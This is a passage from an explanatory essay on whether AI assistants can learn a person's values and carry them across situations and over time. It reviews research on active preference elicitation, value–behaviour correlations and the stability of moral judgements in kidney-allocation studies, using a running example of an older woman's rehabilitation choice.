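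This is a gain for transfer, but it has limits. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula rather than a tested system. His most convincing examples, scorpions and large catastrophes, are things nearly everybody wants to avoid, so predicting that a particular person wants to avoid them takes little knowledge of that person. For values on which people differ, someone still has to find the right connection. A person may get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insists. The structure narrows the possible explanations but often leaves more than one. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because he thinks it is harmless.

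### Asking about the value itself

Another remedy is to supplement observed behaviour with questions. The assistant could ask Ines whether she would mind a taxi she paid for herself. If she said yes, that would count against the idea that she only wants to spare her son, and she could briefly explain her reason.

Blair and colleagues measured how much such questions help in their study of "respectful" behaviour. The full dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful cases, so that guessing gives 50 percent:

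| What the model learned from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full dialogue, including questions about the person's reasons | 68% |
| The person's explanations of the first few examples only | 59% |
| 30 cases that the person had labelled, with no explanations | 59% |
| 30 labelled cases from each participant, pooled into one model | 48% |

The dialogue helped, but 68 percent is still far too low for an assistant that chooses a clinic. The test was also small, with 20 cases for each participant.

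The pooled model's failure is a problem for the two-stage method. The model did no better than guessing because the participants judged respect by twelve different features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same ones. People may not share a grounding for such a value that the first stage could learn, and a program built on a single grounding would be wrong about most people before it estimated any weights.

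### Similarity that matches human judgment

Even with good answers, a system has to decide which new cases resemble the old ones. Ines's past choices are consistent with two predictions about grocery deliveries. If the system treats deliveries as similar to lifts, since both are forms of help, it will predict that she will refuse them. If it treats them as similar to train tickets, since she pays for both, it will predict that she will accept.

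Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied what happens when a machine measures similarity differently from people. They collected people's judgments of how similar briefly described actions were and how well each action scored on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They then gave learning programs fixed similarity judgments from people or various language models. In each round, a program chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's human score as its reward.

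Programs with more human-like similarity judgments learned the values faster, chose fewer bad actions while learning and did better on actions they had not seen before. A robot penalized for stealing candy should also learn to avoid other thefts, which it can do only if it groups them together as people do. In a simplified mathematical model, Wynn and colleagues also found that misjudging how new actions resemble familiar ones does more damage than misjudging how familiar ones resemble each other. This is a problem for an assistant moving from travel to rehabilitation, because nearly all the comparisons that matter there are between old and new cases.

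They describe human-like representations as helpful but insufficient. A system that groups actions the way most people do has a sensible starting point for Ines, but she may see deliveries differently.

### Choosing the next question

Ines will not answer hundreds of questions, so the assistant should ask the most informative ones. Active learning chooses each question based on the answers so far. One method asks about the pair of options for which the current model's prediction is least certain. Another keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences and picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

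Suppose the most safety Ines would give up for one unit of independence is somewhere between 0 and 16 units. The assistant asks whether she would give up 8, and each further question splits the remaining range in half. After four answers, the range is one unit wide. But if she misreads the first question, every later question falls in the wrong half, and the assistant arrives at a precise but wrong figure. Randomly chosen questions are slower, but some of them would fall in the right half and expose the error.

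Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, name three obstacles to active learning: unstable preferences, a model of the wrong form, and noisy answers. Moral psychology suggests that all three are common in moral judgment. In experiments on who should receive a kidney, people shifted the weight they gave to different factors and answered inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues simulated people with each problem, asked them up to 50 questions, and compared active learning with choosing questions at random.

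The experiment represented instability by having people change their preferences partway through. With five features to weigh, the second, probabilistic method recovered from even a complete change and did better than random questions within about 20 more questions. With ten features it did not recover, and both active methods did no better than random questions, or did worse, because their earlier questions had been chosen to suit preferences the person no longer had.

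A model that adds up weighted features has the wrong form if the person follows a rule, such as favouring patients over 50 but ignoring their exact age. It also has the wrong form if the person gives more weight to a patient's children when the patient is young, or relies on something the model leaves out. Active learning kept some of its advantage when the mismatch was small but lost most of it when the mismatch was large, and asking more questions could then only lead to the best model of the wrong form.

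The probabilistic method still beat random questions when the noise came from people who knew their weights but sometimes slipped when two options were close, but active learning hardly ever did better than random when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. If Ines gives inconsistent answers, an assistant therefore needs to determine whether she is making slips or her weights are changing.

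These are again simulations, mostly of people with linear preferences. Keswani and colleagues also think that designers could correct for many of the problems if they knew about them in advance, for instance by giving early answers less weight or allowing features to interact. The assistant could look for the problems by asking about a few random pairs and repeating a few old questions later. If Ines reverses herself only on close calls, it can keep choosing its questions actively, but if she does so on pairs that once seemed easy, it should rely less on her earlier answers and ask her what has changed.

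## Whether a person's values carry over between situations

Suppose Ines's assistant has learned from questions about travel that convenience counts twice as much for her as sustainability. If her boiler then breaks down, the assistant has to assume that she weighs the two values the same way for heating before it can apply this ratio. More questions about travel would not test that assumption.

### Three conditions for transfer

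Even if Ines cares about each value as much as before, weights learned in one domain are only reliable in another under three conditions:

1. The names of the values mean the same thing in both domains.
2. An alignment score of a given size stands for the same amount of the value in both.
3. The values affect each other in the same way in both.

The name of a value can mean different things in different contexts, as "fairness" does in the two uHelp communities that Osman and d'Inverno describe. A weight learned for one meaning does not show how much the other matters. The meaning could also change for one person. When Ines travels, independence may mean not needing a lift, and after a hip fracture it may mean deciding for herself when to eat.

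A change in how values interact is harder to notice. Suppose independence has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, and that the flat scores 0.8 for independence and 0.2 for safety, while the clinic scores 0.4 and 0.9. The flat wins by 1.8 to 1.7. But during her recovery, independence may be worth more to Ines when she is also safe, since another fall could end it. The assistant can represent this with an extra term:

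total = 2 × independence + 1 × safety + k × independence × safety

With k = 1, the clinic scores higher, at 2.06 to 1.96. If all her journeys were about equally safe, we could not estimate k from her travel choices, because its effect would look like part of the weight for independence.

The conditions also affect what the assistant should conclude when a prediction fails. If Ines refuses lifts but hands her tax return to her son, she may not see paperwork as a matter of independence. Or she may, but handing over a tax return reduces her independence very little. She may also see sharing her accounts with him as a sign of trust. She could give independence the same weight in all three cases.

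### A heating choice with two answers

The condition about scales can fail even when the names and the interactions stay the same. Suppose Ines can choose between a gas boiler and a pellet stove that she has to refill and clean. The assistant applies the weights it learned from travel, 2 for convenience and 1 for sustainability:

| | Gas boiler | Pellet stove |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience score | −1 | −4 |
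| Sustainability score | −20 | −5 |
| Total | −22 | −13 |
| Total with sustainability divided by 10 | −4 | −8.5 |

The stove wins on the original scores. But the sustainability scores of her journeys only ran from 0 to about −2, so a programmer might divide the sustainability scores for heating by 10 to match that range. The boiler would then win, as it would with any divisor above 2.5, because its lead of 3 in convenience is worth 6, and the stove's lead of 15 in sustainability would be worth less than that.

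Each scaling has a reasonable argument behind it. If a point of sustainability stands for a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, the scores should stay as they are, because a tonne from a boiler does as much harm as a tonne from a car. But Ines may have been comparing the cleanest journey on offer with the dirtiest. Her weight would then describe how much she cares about that range, and the range for heating should be shrunk to match it. The travel data can't show which scaling is right, because both give the same predictions for every journey.

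A physical unit would only help with sustainability. For convenience, no obvious unit covers both a twenty-minute delay and a stove that needs filling every evening. The assistant could ask Ines which bothers her more, and a few such comparisons would put convenience on a common scale.

It could also ask her to choose between the boiler and the stove. If she chose the stove, the divisor would have to be below 2.5, and one or two more questions would narrow the range further. This is much quicker than learning her weights from scratch, but it relies on evidence from the new domain, which she cannot always supply.

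When she can't, the assistant might look at how other people with similar travel habits heat their homes, since many people have bought boilers. De Font-Reaulx points out that Spotify uses this kind of population data to predict what a listener will think of a band she has never heard. He doubts that the method extends to highly personal situations, which have few precedents. Few people have faced Ines's exact choice about where to recover.

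### How well measured values predict conduct

Whether people's values carry over between situations is partly an empirical question. Psychologists usually study it by measuring how important a value is to each of many people and correlating that with what they do. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, reported three studies of common, recurrent behaviours. Their method was to pick behaviours in advance that should mainly express one value and then compare the importance of the value with how often people behave that way. The strength of the link depended on the value:

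| Link with the behaviours that express it | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms may explain the difference. Most people help their friends whether or not benevolence ranks high for them, so we can infer little about a person's priorities from their helping. This is a problem for Ines's assistant, because its decision depends on self-direction, which has a moderate link with behaviour, and security, which has a marginal one.

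Later work broadly supports the theory, with exceptions. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 18 of 19 values correlated significantly with the behaviours meant to express them, and 11 correlated more strongly with those behaviours than with any others. The one value without a significant correlation was self-direction in action, the freedom to determine what one does. Of the 19 values, it is the closest to Ines's independence.

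In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, which were not chosen to suit the theory. Most single acts correlated only weakly with any value. Correlations with several acts combined averaged 0.32 or 0.37, depending on the statistical method. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means that someone in the upper half on the value has about a 62 percent chance of being in the upper half on the behaviour, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Even this modest correlation may be partly due to chance, because the researchers searched a large pool of acts for links instead of predicting them.

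Averages like these may understate how closely behaviour follows a value among the people who care about it most. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, estimated the correlation at different levels of importance in a large and varied sample, and found that the more important a value was to people, the more closely their behaviour followed it. The pattern held even for behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as how much people spend on clothing and footwear. An assistant therefore has better grounds for carrying over the values at the top of someone's list than those in the middle. However, participants reported their own behaviour, and someone who thinks of herself as independent may remember her independent acts more easily.

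A weak correlation between a value and a behaviour can also hide a strong influence. Skimina and colleagues cite the idea of value-ambivalent behaviour, which some people perform for one value and others for an opposing one. Some donors give to charity out of concern for strangers, and others for the status it brings. Across all donors, these opposing motives can cancel out in the correlation, even though each donor is acting on her values. An assistant therefore has reason to find out why Ines does something before it applies a general finding about what such behaviour means.

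### From one kind of conduct to another

Studies of this sort compare different people. An assistant also needs to know whether a person who acts on a value in one part of life acts on it in others. Environmental behaviour provides the best evidence, because the same concern could affect a person's heating, shopping, travel and politics.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between pro-environmental behaviours* (Ciocîrlan, Baird and Rowe, 2025) combined 1,888 correlations from 26 studies that measured at least two such behaviours. The average correlation was 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. On the same bell-curve assumption, knowing that someone is in the upper half for one green behaviour raises the chance that she is in the upper half for another from 50 to about 55 percent. Two ways of saving energy, such as turning off lights and buying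 efficient appliances, correlated at 0.24 on average, while saving energy and taking civic action correlated at 0.11.

Ciocîrlan and colleagues think the overall pattern suggests that a common environmental factor may lie behind the behaviours, though such a factor would explain little of any one of them. But their analysis correlates behaviours with each other, and people with the same values can have very different opportunities to act on them. A tenant, for example, can turn off the lights but can't replace the boiler. The figure of 0.16 is therefore a poor estimate of how stable the values are, but it does suggest that a system with data only on people's behaviour should be cautious about predicting one behaviour from another.

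The assistant could instead predict each kind of behaviour from a person's attitude towards it, such as Ines's opinion of pellet stoves. *Values, identity and pro-environmental behaviour* (Gatersleben, Murtagh and Abrahamse, 2012) describes attitudes as relatively good predictors, but only of specific behaviours, and suggests that values and identities may affect a wider range. When the assistant knows Ines's attitude to the option she is considering, it should rely on that, and otherwise use her values.

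### When a value comes into play

A value can also fail to affect a choice because the person isn't thinking about it. Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated decision-making*, tested this in six studies. In one, they used an unrelated task to bring environmental values to mind (priming), then had participants choose between televisions. Priming made people pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight and choose greener products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, drawing people's attention to themselves led them to donate in line with their altruistic values if those values were similarly central.

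On this account, a value's weight learned in one situation affects a choice in another only if the value is central to the person and something brings it to mind. Six studies found the same general result, which is encouraging, but many priming experiments from that period have since failed to replicate, so the exact conditions are somewhat uncertain.

Verplanken and Holland also found that people made choices in line with a value after they had acted against it in an unrelated context. This could badly mislead a system that learns values from what people do. If Ines took a flight she felt guilty about, the assistant would lower its estimate of how much she cares about sustainability when she was most likely to choose the greener boiler.

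Skimina and colleagues use two terms to distinguish having a value from acting on it. A value trait is how important a value is to someone in general, and a value state is how important it is to them during a particular activity. On this view, a benevolent person responds more readily to situations that call for benevolence but does not act benevolently every time. In the researchers' second study, 374 people reported seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how much each of nine values mattered to them while they did it, which gave 9,416 acts.

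If nothing in the boiler shop reminds Ines of the environment, the best prediction of what she would buy leaves sustainability out. But she would probably not want an assistant to copy her oversight. A system that acts on her behalf therefore has reason to use the trait, while a system that only forecasts her purchases should use the state. The two systems can recommend different boilers even when they have identical information about her values.

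### The case that circumstances matter more

Situationists think that this dependence on circumstances is much stronger. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict behaviour from broad character traits such as honesty and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.30. People who behaved honestly in one setting often did not in another. The philosopher John Doris applied this to ethics in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that few people have traits that reliably produce the same kind of conduct in very different situations, and that people instead have local traits, such as honesty with friends about money.

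One experiment Doris relies on is Darley and Batson's 1973 study of 40 theology students. The students had to walk to another building to give a talk, and on the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they were late, 10 percent offered help, compared with 63 percent of those with time to spare. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. Presumably most of these students valued helping, yet being a few minutes late influenced what they did more than that value did.

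A defender of stable values can answer that the students who hurried past also valued punctuality, since people were waiting for them. The weights they gave their values may have stayed the same while their options changed. This is a fair reply, but it is convincing only if someone had measured beforehand how much the students cared about punctuality. Otherwise, the defender could add a new value after every surprising act. No conduct could then count against the theory, and it would be no use for predicting what Ines will do next.

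It is also unclear how much of the case against traits applies to values. A trait describes what someone tends to do, while a value is something she considers important, and a person can care about punctuality and still always be late. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that the two are related in sensible ways but generally not strongly, so they are distinct. Evidence that Ines's conduct varies is therefore not direct evidence that her values do. But varying conduct still makes her values harder to infer for an assistant that learns from what she does.

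If Doris is right, the assistant should store each weight together with the situations it came from, and treat it as little more than a guess anywhere else. Mischel later became less sceptical. With Yuichi Shoda, he found that people can be quite consistent in how their behaviour varies, so that one child is regularly aggressive when adults warn him and another when other children tease him. A weight for Ines could similarly be high when the help comes from her son and low when it comes from someone she pays. The assistant can apply this pattern to a new situation only if it can recognise which kind of situation it is.

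### Adding up many acts

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed the main statistical reply to Mischel. He argued that a single act, like a single exam question, is an unreliable measure because mood and chance affect it. Averaging over many acts largely cancels out these influences and reveals the person's consistency.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that any two acts from different situations correlate at 0.16, the average for environmental behaviours. The table shows how well an average over several acts predicts an average over the same number of new ones, and how well it predicts one new act:

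| Acts observed, each in a different situation | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The middle column supports Epstein. Behaviour that looks almost random one act at a time can be highly predictable on average. But the last column cannot rise above 0.40, the square root of 0.16, however much the assistant observes. Consistency on average is therefore more useful for some tasks than others. An assistant that makes hundreds of small purchases for Ines should get the overall balance about right, but one that has to choose where she recovers is making a single decision, so the 0.40 limit applies.

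The table also assumes that the acts come from different situations. Forty train journeys to the same sister are nearly the same act forty times, and averaging them gives a very precise estimate of what Ines does about that journey. Ten choices about money, visitors, cooking and doctors would be far more useful for predicting what she does elsewhere. A designer who wants weights that carry over to new situations should therefore spread a limited number of questions across as many parts of Ines's life as possible.

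### Considerations that change direction

All of this assumes that a value always counts in the same direction, even if sometimes weakly. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that we can rely on this. He defends moral particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. His fullest account is *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

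In one of Dancy's examples, I have borrowed a book from you. Normally that is a reason to return it to you, but if I find out that you stole it from the library, it is no longer a reason to do so at all. Dancy uses an example about belief to support the claim that a reason can also reverse completely. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue. He argues that reasons for action behave in the same way.

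Ines's choices could easily contain such a reversal. Her son's company is a reason for her to go to Sunday lunch, but it may be a reason to prefer the clinic to care in her flat, where he would be washing and dressing her. If so, an assistant that learned a positive weight for his company from her social life would wrongly count it in favour of care in her flat, which is worse than carrying over no weight at all.

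A generalist replies that the assistant has weighted the wrong feature. Ines likes companionship and dislikes being dependent, both at lunch and in the flat. Her son's visits bring companionship without dependence on Sundays, but they bring both during her recovery. A positive weight for companionship and a negative weight for dependence account for both of her choices, and neither weight changes sign. De Font-Reaulx's account of instrumental values supports this reply, because the value of a means can reverse when its effects change, even if the value of the end stays the same.

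The same reply applies to an example in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025). One person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because its pollution is bad for the community. Tzeng and Dignum use the example to show that context changes the link between abstract values and actions. It does, but both people favor what is good for the community. They disagree about whether the factory is, so a better grounding of that value might settle their disagreement.

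Dancy can object that the search for finer features may never end. Companionship may be unwelcome to someone in pain, and a refinement that accounts for this may have exceptions of its own. Generalists have two answers. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a principle can include its exceptions, as in a duty to return what one has borrowed unless the lender stole it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in how reasons work, because otherwise people could not learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases, as they plainly do. A particularist can reply that people learn a skill rather than a rule. Whether language models acquire a comparable skill is an empirical question.

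For an assistant, the dispute is about how many exceptions there are and whether it can recognise them. The rule suggested earlier multiplies a value's general importance by its relevance in a context. It can represent the stolen book with a relevance of 0, but it can't represent a reversal, because relevance runs only from 0 to 1. Allowing negative relevance would fix this, as long as the sign doesn't come from the same choices that the assistant is trying to predict. The easiest way to learn the sign is to ask Ines. When she tells the assistant that she enjoys her son's company, it can ask when she would rather he stayed away.

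## Whether a person's values hold still over time

Some of the assistant's information about Ines is three years old. If her values have changed since then, comparing travel with rehabilitation won't help, because the assistant would be carrying over values she no longer has. Psychologists have studied whether values change by giving people the same questionnaire years apart. More recently, researchers have asked people to make the same moral choice many times within two weeks. The results seem to conflict, because the questionnaire answers suggest that values change slowly over decades, while many people reverse their moral choices within days.

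### Abstract values over years

A study that follows the same people can compare their answers in several ways. The mean importance of a value shows whether the group has come to care more or less about it. A rank-order correlation compares people's positions, so it is high for security if those who cared most about it at the start still care more than the others. If everyone became equally more concerned with security, its mean would rise but its rank-order correlation would still be 1. Profile stability compares the order of one person's values at two dates.

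*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart, using Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone in the upper half on a value is still there at the later survey, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

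| Study | Time between surveys | Average rank-order correlation | Chance of staying in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues, first interval | 4 years | 0.69 | 74% |
| Vecchione and colleagues, second interval | 4 years | 0.77 | 78% |
| Lake and colleagues | 2 years | 0.55 | 69% |
| Leijen and colleagues, successive surveys | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 | 68% |
| Leijen and colleagues, first and last surveys | 12 years | 0.44 | 65% |

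In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 and found that their value priorities were highly stable over three years. Among women, however, the stability of conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined.

The correlations in the table are highest for people in their twenties over four years, even though other studies find that values change most in the young. Differences between the questionnaires probably explain more of this than differences between the people. The Dutch panel used items from an older questionnaire, which the researchers matched to nine of Schwartz's values, while the Australian participants picked the most and least important value from sets of five.

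Measurement error can also explain much of why these correlations fall below 1. In the Dutch panel, surveys three years apart correlated almost as highly as surveys one year apart. If nobody's values changed within a year, error alone lowered the one-year correlation from 1 to 0.53. The same error affects the twelve-year correlation of 0.44, so the values themselves would have correlated at about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83 over twelve years. If some values did change in the first year, the true figure would be lower. On this estimate, Ines's old answers lose accuracy slowly, though one short questionnaire would have measured her values imprecisely even when she took it.

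Other limits inflate the stability figures. Only 24 percent of the original Dutch respondents answered all seven surveys, and people who stay in a panel for twelve years may lead steadier lives than those who leave. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* also reports that most studies following adults have covered three years or less.

### Which values change, and in whom

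The average importance of some values changes over time. In Vecchione and colleagues' sample, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important over the eight years, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed the same. Milfont and colleagues' older sample also moved towards conservation and self-transcendence, but away from openness to change.

In the Dutch panel, values changed most among Millennials, less in each older generation, and almost not at all in the oldest. Millennials, who were in their teens and twenties at the start, came to value stimulation and power less, and benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security more. According to Leijen and colleagues' model, about two thirds of the gap in stimulation between Millennials and the oldest generation closed within twelve years. Hedonism mattered more to younger generations but did not change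 in any of them, so a designer relying on a survey from a single year could easily make the mistake of expecting people to value pleasure less as they age.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years. They conclude that values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

*The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four longitudinal studies that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values tend to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. Vecchione and colleagues found the same pattern. Independent errors in answering would not produce this pattern, so it is evidence that at least some of the change is real. Passing moods could still produce it, since a frightening week could raise security and conformity together and lower stimulation.

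Profile stability is the most relevant measure for Ines's assistant, because the assistant has to know how she ranks her own values. Over the twelve years in the Netherlands, the median correlation between a person's earlier and later order of values was 0.70. A quarter of people had correlations below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their order. Even the median somewhat overstates how stable a person's own priorities are, because most people rank benevolence high and power low, so two strangers' lists would also correlate. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports an average profile stability over three years of 0.66 overall, but only 0.45 for what distinguished each person from the rest. Only this distinctive part gives the assistant information about Ines that it could not have guessed from other people.

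Stability also seems to depend on how much someone cares about a value. Lake and colleagues estimated that the two-year correlation for self-direction in action was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.76 at the 80th. Most values followed this pattern, but benevolence and security did not clearly do so, perhaps again because of social norms. Personality traits did not show the pattern.

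The scoring may exaggerate this result. Each score is the square root of the ratio of how often a person picks a value as most important to how often she picks it as least important. Unimportant values therefore all score between 0.25 and 1, while important ones spread out between 1 and 4. The method estimates correlations from slopes, which can be steeper where the scores are more spread out. Lake and colleagues ran a check that included ordinary rating scales and found results in the same direction, but it compared neighbouring values and different scales rather than different years.

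For independence in particular, stability depends heavily on age. Self-direction had a twelve-year correlation of 0.27 among Dutch Millennials, 0.57 among Baby-boomers and 0.40 in the oldest generation. If Ines is in her sixties, an old record of how much she values independence is probably worth keeping, but the same record for her grandchild would be much less useful.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

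Questionnaires like these measure values in general, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested particular judgements. They asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

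Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same case is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80 percent. Study Two showed each repeated pair twice a session, so participants could see it up to 20 times. These are two of its six pairs:

| | Contested pair: A | Contested pair: B | Clear pair: A | Clear pair: B |
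|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of all answers | 63% | 37% | 99% | 1% |
| Average response stability | 86% | | 99% | |

Average stability was 86 to 88 percent for the three contested pairs and about 99 percent for the three clear ones. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time, while a few split their answers to a contested pair evenly. In Study One, only one pair was really contested, and its average stability was 90 percent.

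Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgement on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The samples in the kidney research are small, however, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might give either more or less stable answers.

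### What a score of 86 percent can prove

Suppose a person's weights never change but her answers contain random error, as in the Bradley-Terry model. She would then pick one patient over another 86 percent of the time when the log-odds favoring that patient are 1.8, and 99 percent of the time when they are 4.6. Fixed weights can therefore produce both of Study Two's main results, so the averages don't show that anyone's values changed.

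Low scores are also easy to misread, because someone who decided by tossing a coin would usually score above 50 percent. Response stability counts whichever side comes up more, and ten tosses usually give more of one side than the other. A coin tosser's average score is about 66 percent with six repetitions, 62 percent with ten and 59 percent with twenty. Seeing a case fewer times therefore makes a person look slightly more stable.

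The score also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose one person picks patient A in the first eight sessions and patient B in the last two, while another picks B only in the third and seventh. Both score 80 percent, but the first person probably changed her mind, while the second probably wavered.

Comparing how often a person's answers differ within a session and between sessions would help separate error from change. If someone has fixed weights and picks option A from a pair 86 percent of the time, any two of her answers to that pair differ about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If she answers without error but changes her mind between sessions, her two answers in each session always agree, and answers from before and after the change always differ. Boerstler and colleagues could make this comparison with Study Two's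 data, because each pair came up twice a session, but they do not report it.

Boerstler and colleagues report several clues about why answers vary. Haste seems an unlikely cause, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Accidental selections are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. The gap between the two patients' totals, calculated from each person's estimated weights, explains more. For the contested pairs, people were more stable when this gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Random error around fixed weights would have the same effect.

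### Comparing models from different sessions

Six repeated pairs are a small sample of a person's judgement, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the answers to all the other pairs. They trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients, which in Study Two meant 5.76 million pairs. If the models from two sessions make the same predictions, the person probably decided in much the same way in both.

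The table gives results for random forests, which are models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Two unrelated models would agree on about half the pairs by chance, so the last column subtracts 0.5 from the agreement and divides the result by 0.5. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Models compared in Study Two | Answers used for each model | Average agreement | Corrected for chance |
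|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | One session | 79.6% | 0.59 |
| Different people | All sessions | 73.4% | 0.47 |
| A perfectly fixed rule, different sessions | One session | 88.6% | 0.77 |

The fixed rule was a strict priority order written by the researchers. It gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by elderly dependents, and then went through the other features in order. The researchers applied it without error to the pairs that the participants had seen. The models fitted to its answers still gave different answers on 11.4 percent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to recover even a simple rule exactly.

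Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 79.6 and 88.6 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap is not enough to show this, because the rule that scored 88.6 percent never makes a mistake. A simulated person with fixed weights who sometimes erred on close calls would also score lower. A comparison between real people and simulated people like this is needed to find out how much of the gap is due to change.

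Models of the same person agree with each other only about six points more than models of different people do, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. But the models of different people learned from up to ten times as many answers, which makes them more accurate and probably raises their agreement. With equal data, the difference would probably be larger.

### Four groups of people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study on a larger scale. It had up to five sessions and described each patient by eight features. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and changed least when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. (The paper's formula for response stability is the same as Boerstler and colleagues',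 but the sentence introducing it describes the opposite, the share of answers that depart from the usual one.)

Closeness mattered here too, and the finding is more convincing this time because the researchers estimated each person's weights only from the pairs that were not repeated. Inconsistent answers to a repeated pair therefore could not make its two patients look closer together.

Model stability is the agreement, corrected for chance, between models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions. Keswani and colleagues found that it was lower for sessions that were further apart (rank correlation of −0.12). This is better evidence of change than any average, because purely random errors would not reduce agreement more over longer gaps. The effect is small, though, and was measured over days rather than years.

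The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They started with fairly simple models and relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout and changed their models little |
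| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the importance of each shifted between sessions |

Keswani and colleagues suggest different explanations for each pattern. The people with stable answers may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped considering everything else. The third group may have kept to one complex way of deciding that often produced close calls. The last group, who decided faster than the third, may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so they want future studies to ask people for their reasons.

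The labels are relative, because splitting at the median makes about half the participants "unstable" on each measure, however steady they all are. Keswani and colleagues report that model shift in the last group rose strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculate model shift by adding up the squared changes between successive sessions, so the total can never fall. If the estimated importance of waiting time went from 0.5 to 0.4, back to 0.5 and then to 0.4 again, the total would rise each time, although the estimate was only alternating between two values.

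People whose answers and models were both unstable were harder to predict than people who were stable on both. Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together, though this model made more errors than the personal ones in every group. Part of the difference is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a case 86 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14 percent of the time, and no model can do better without knowing when she will answer differently.

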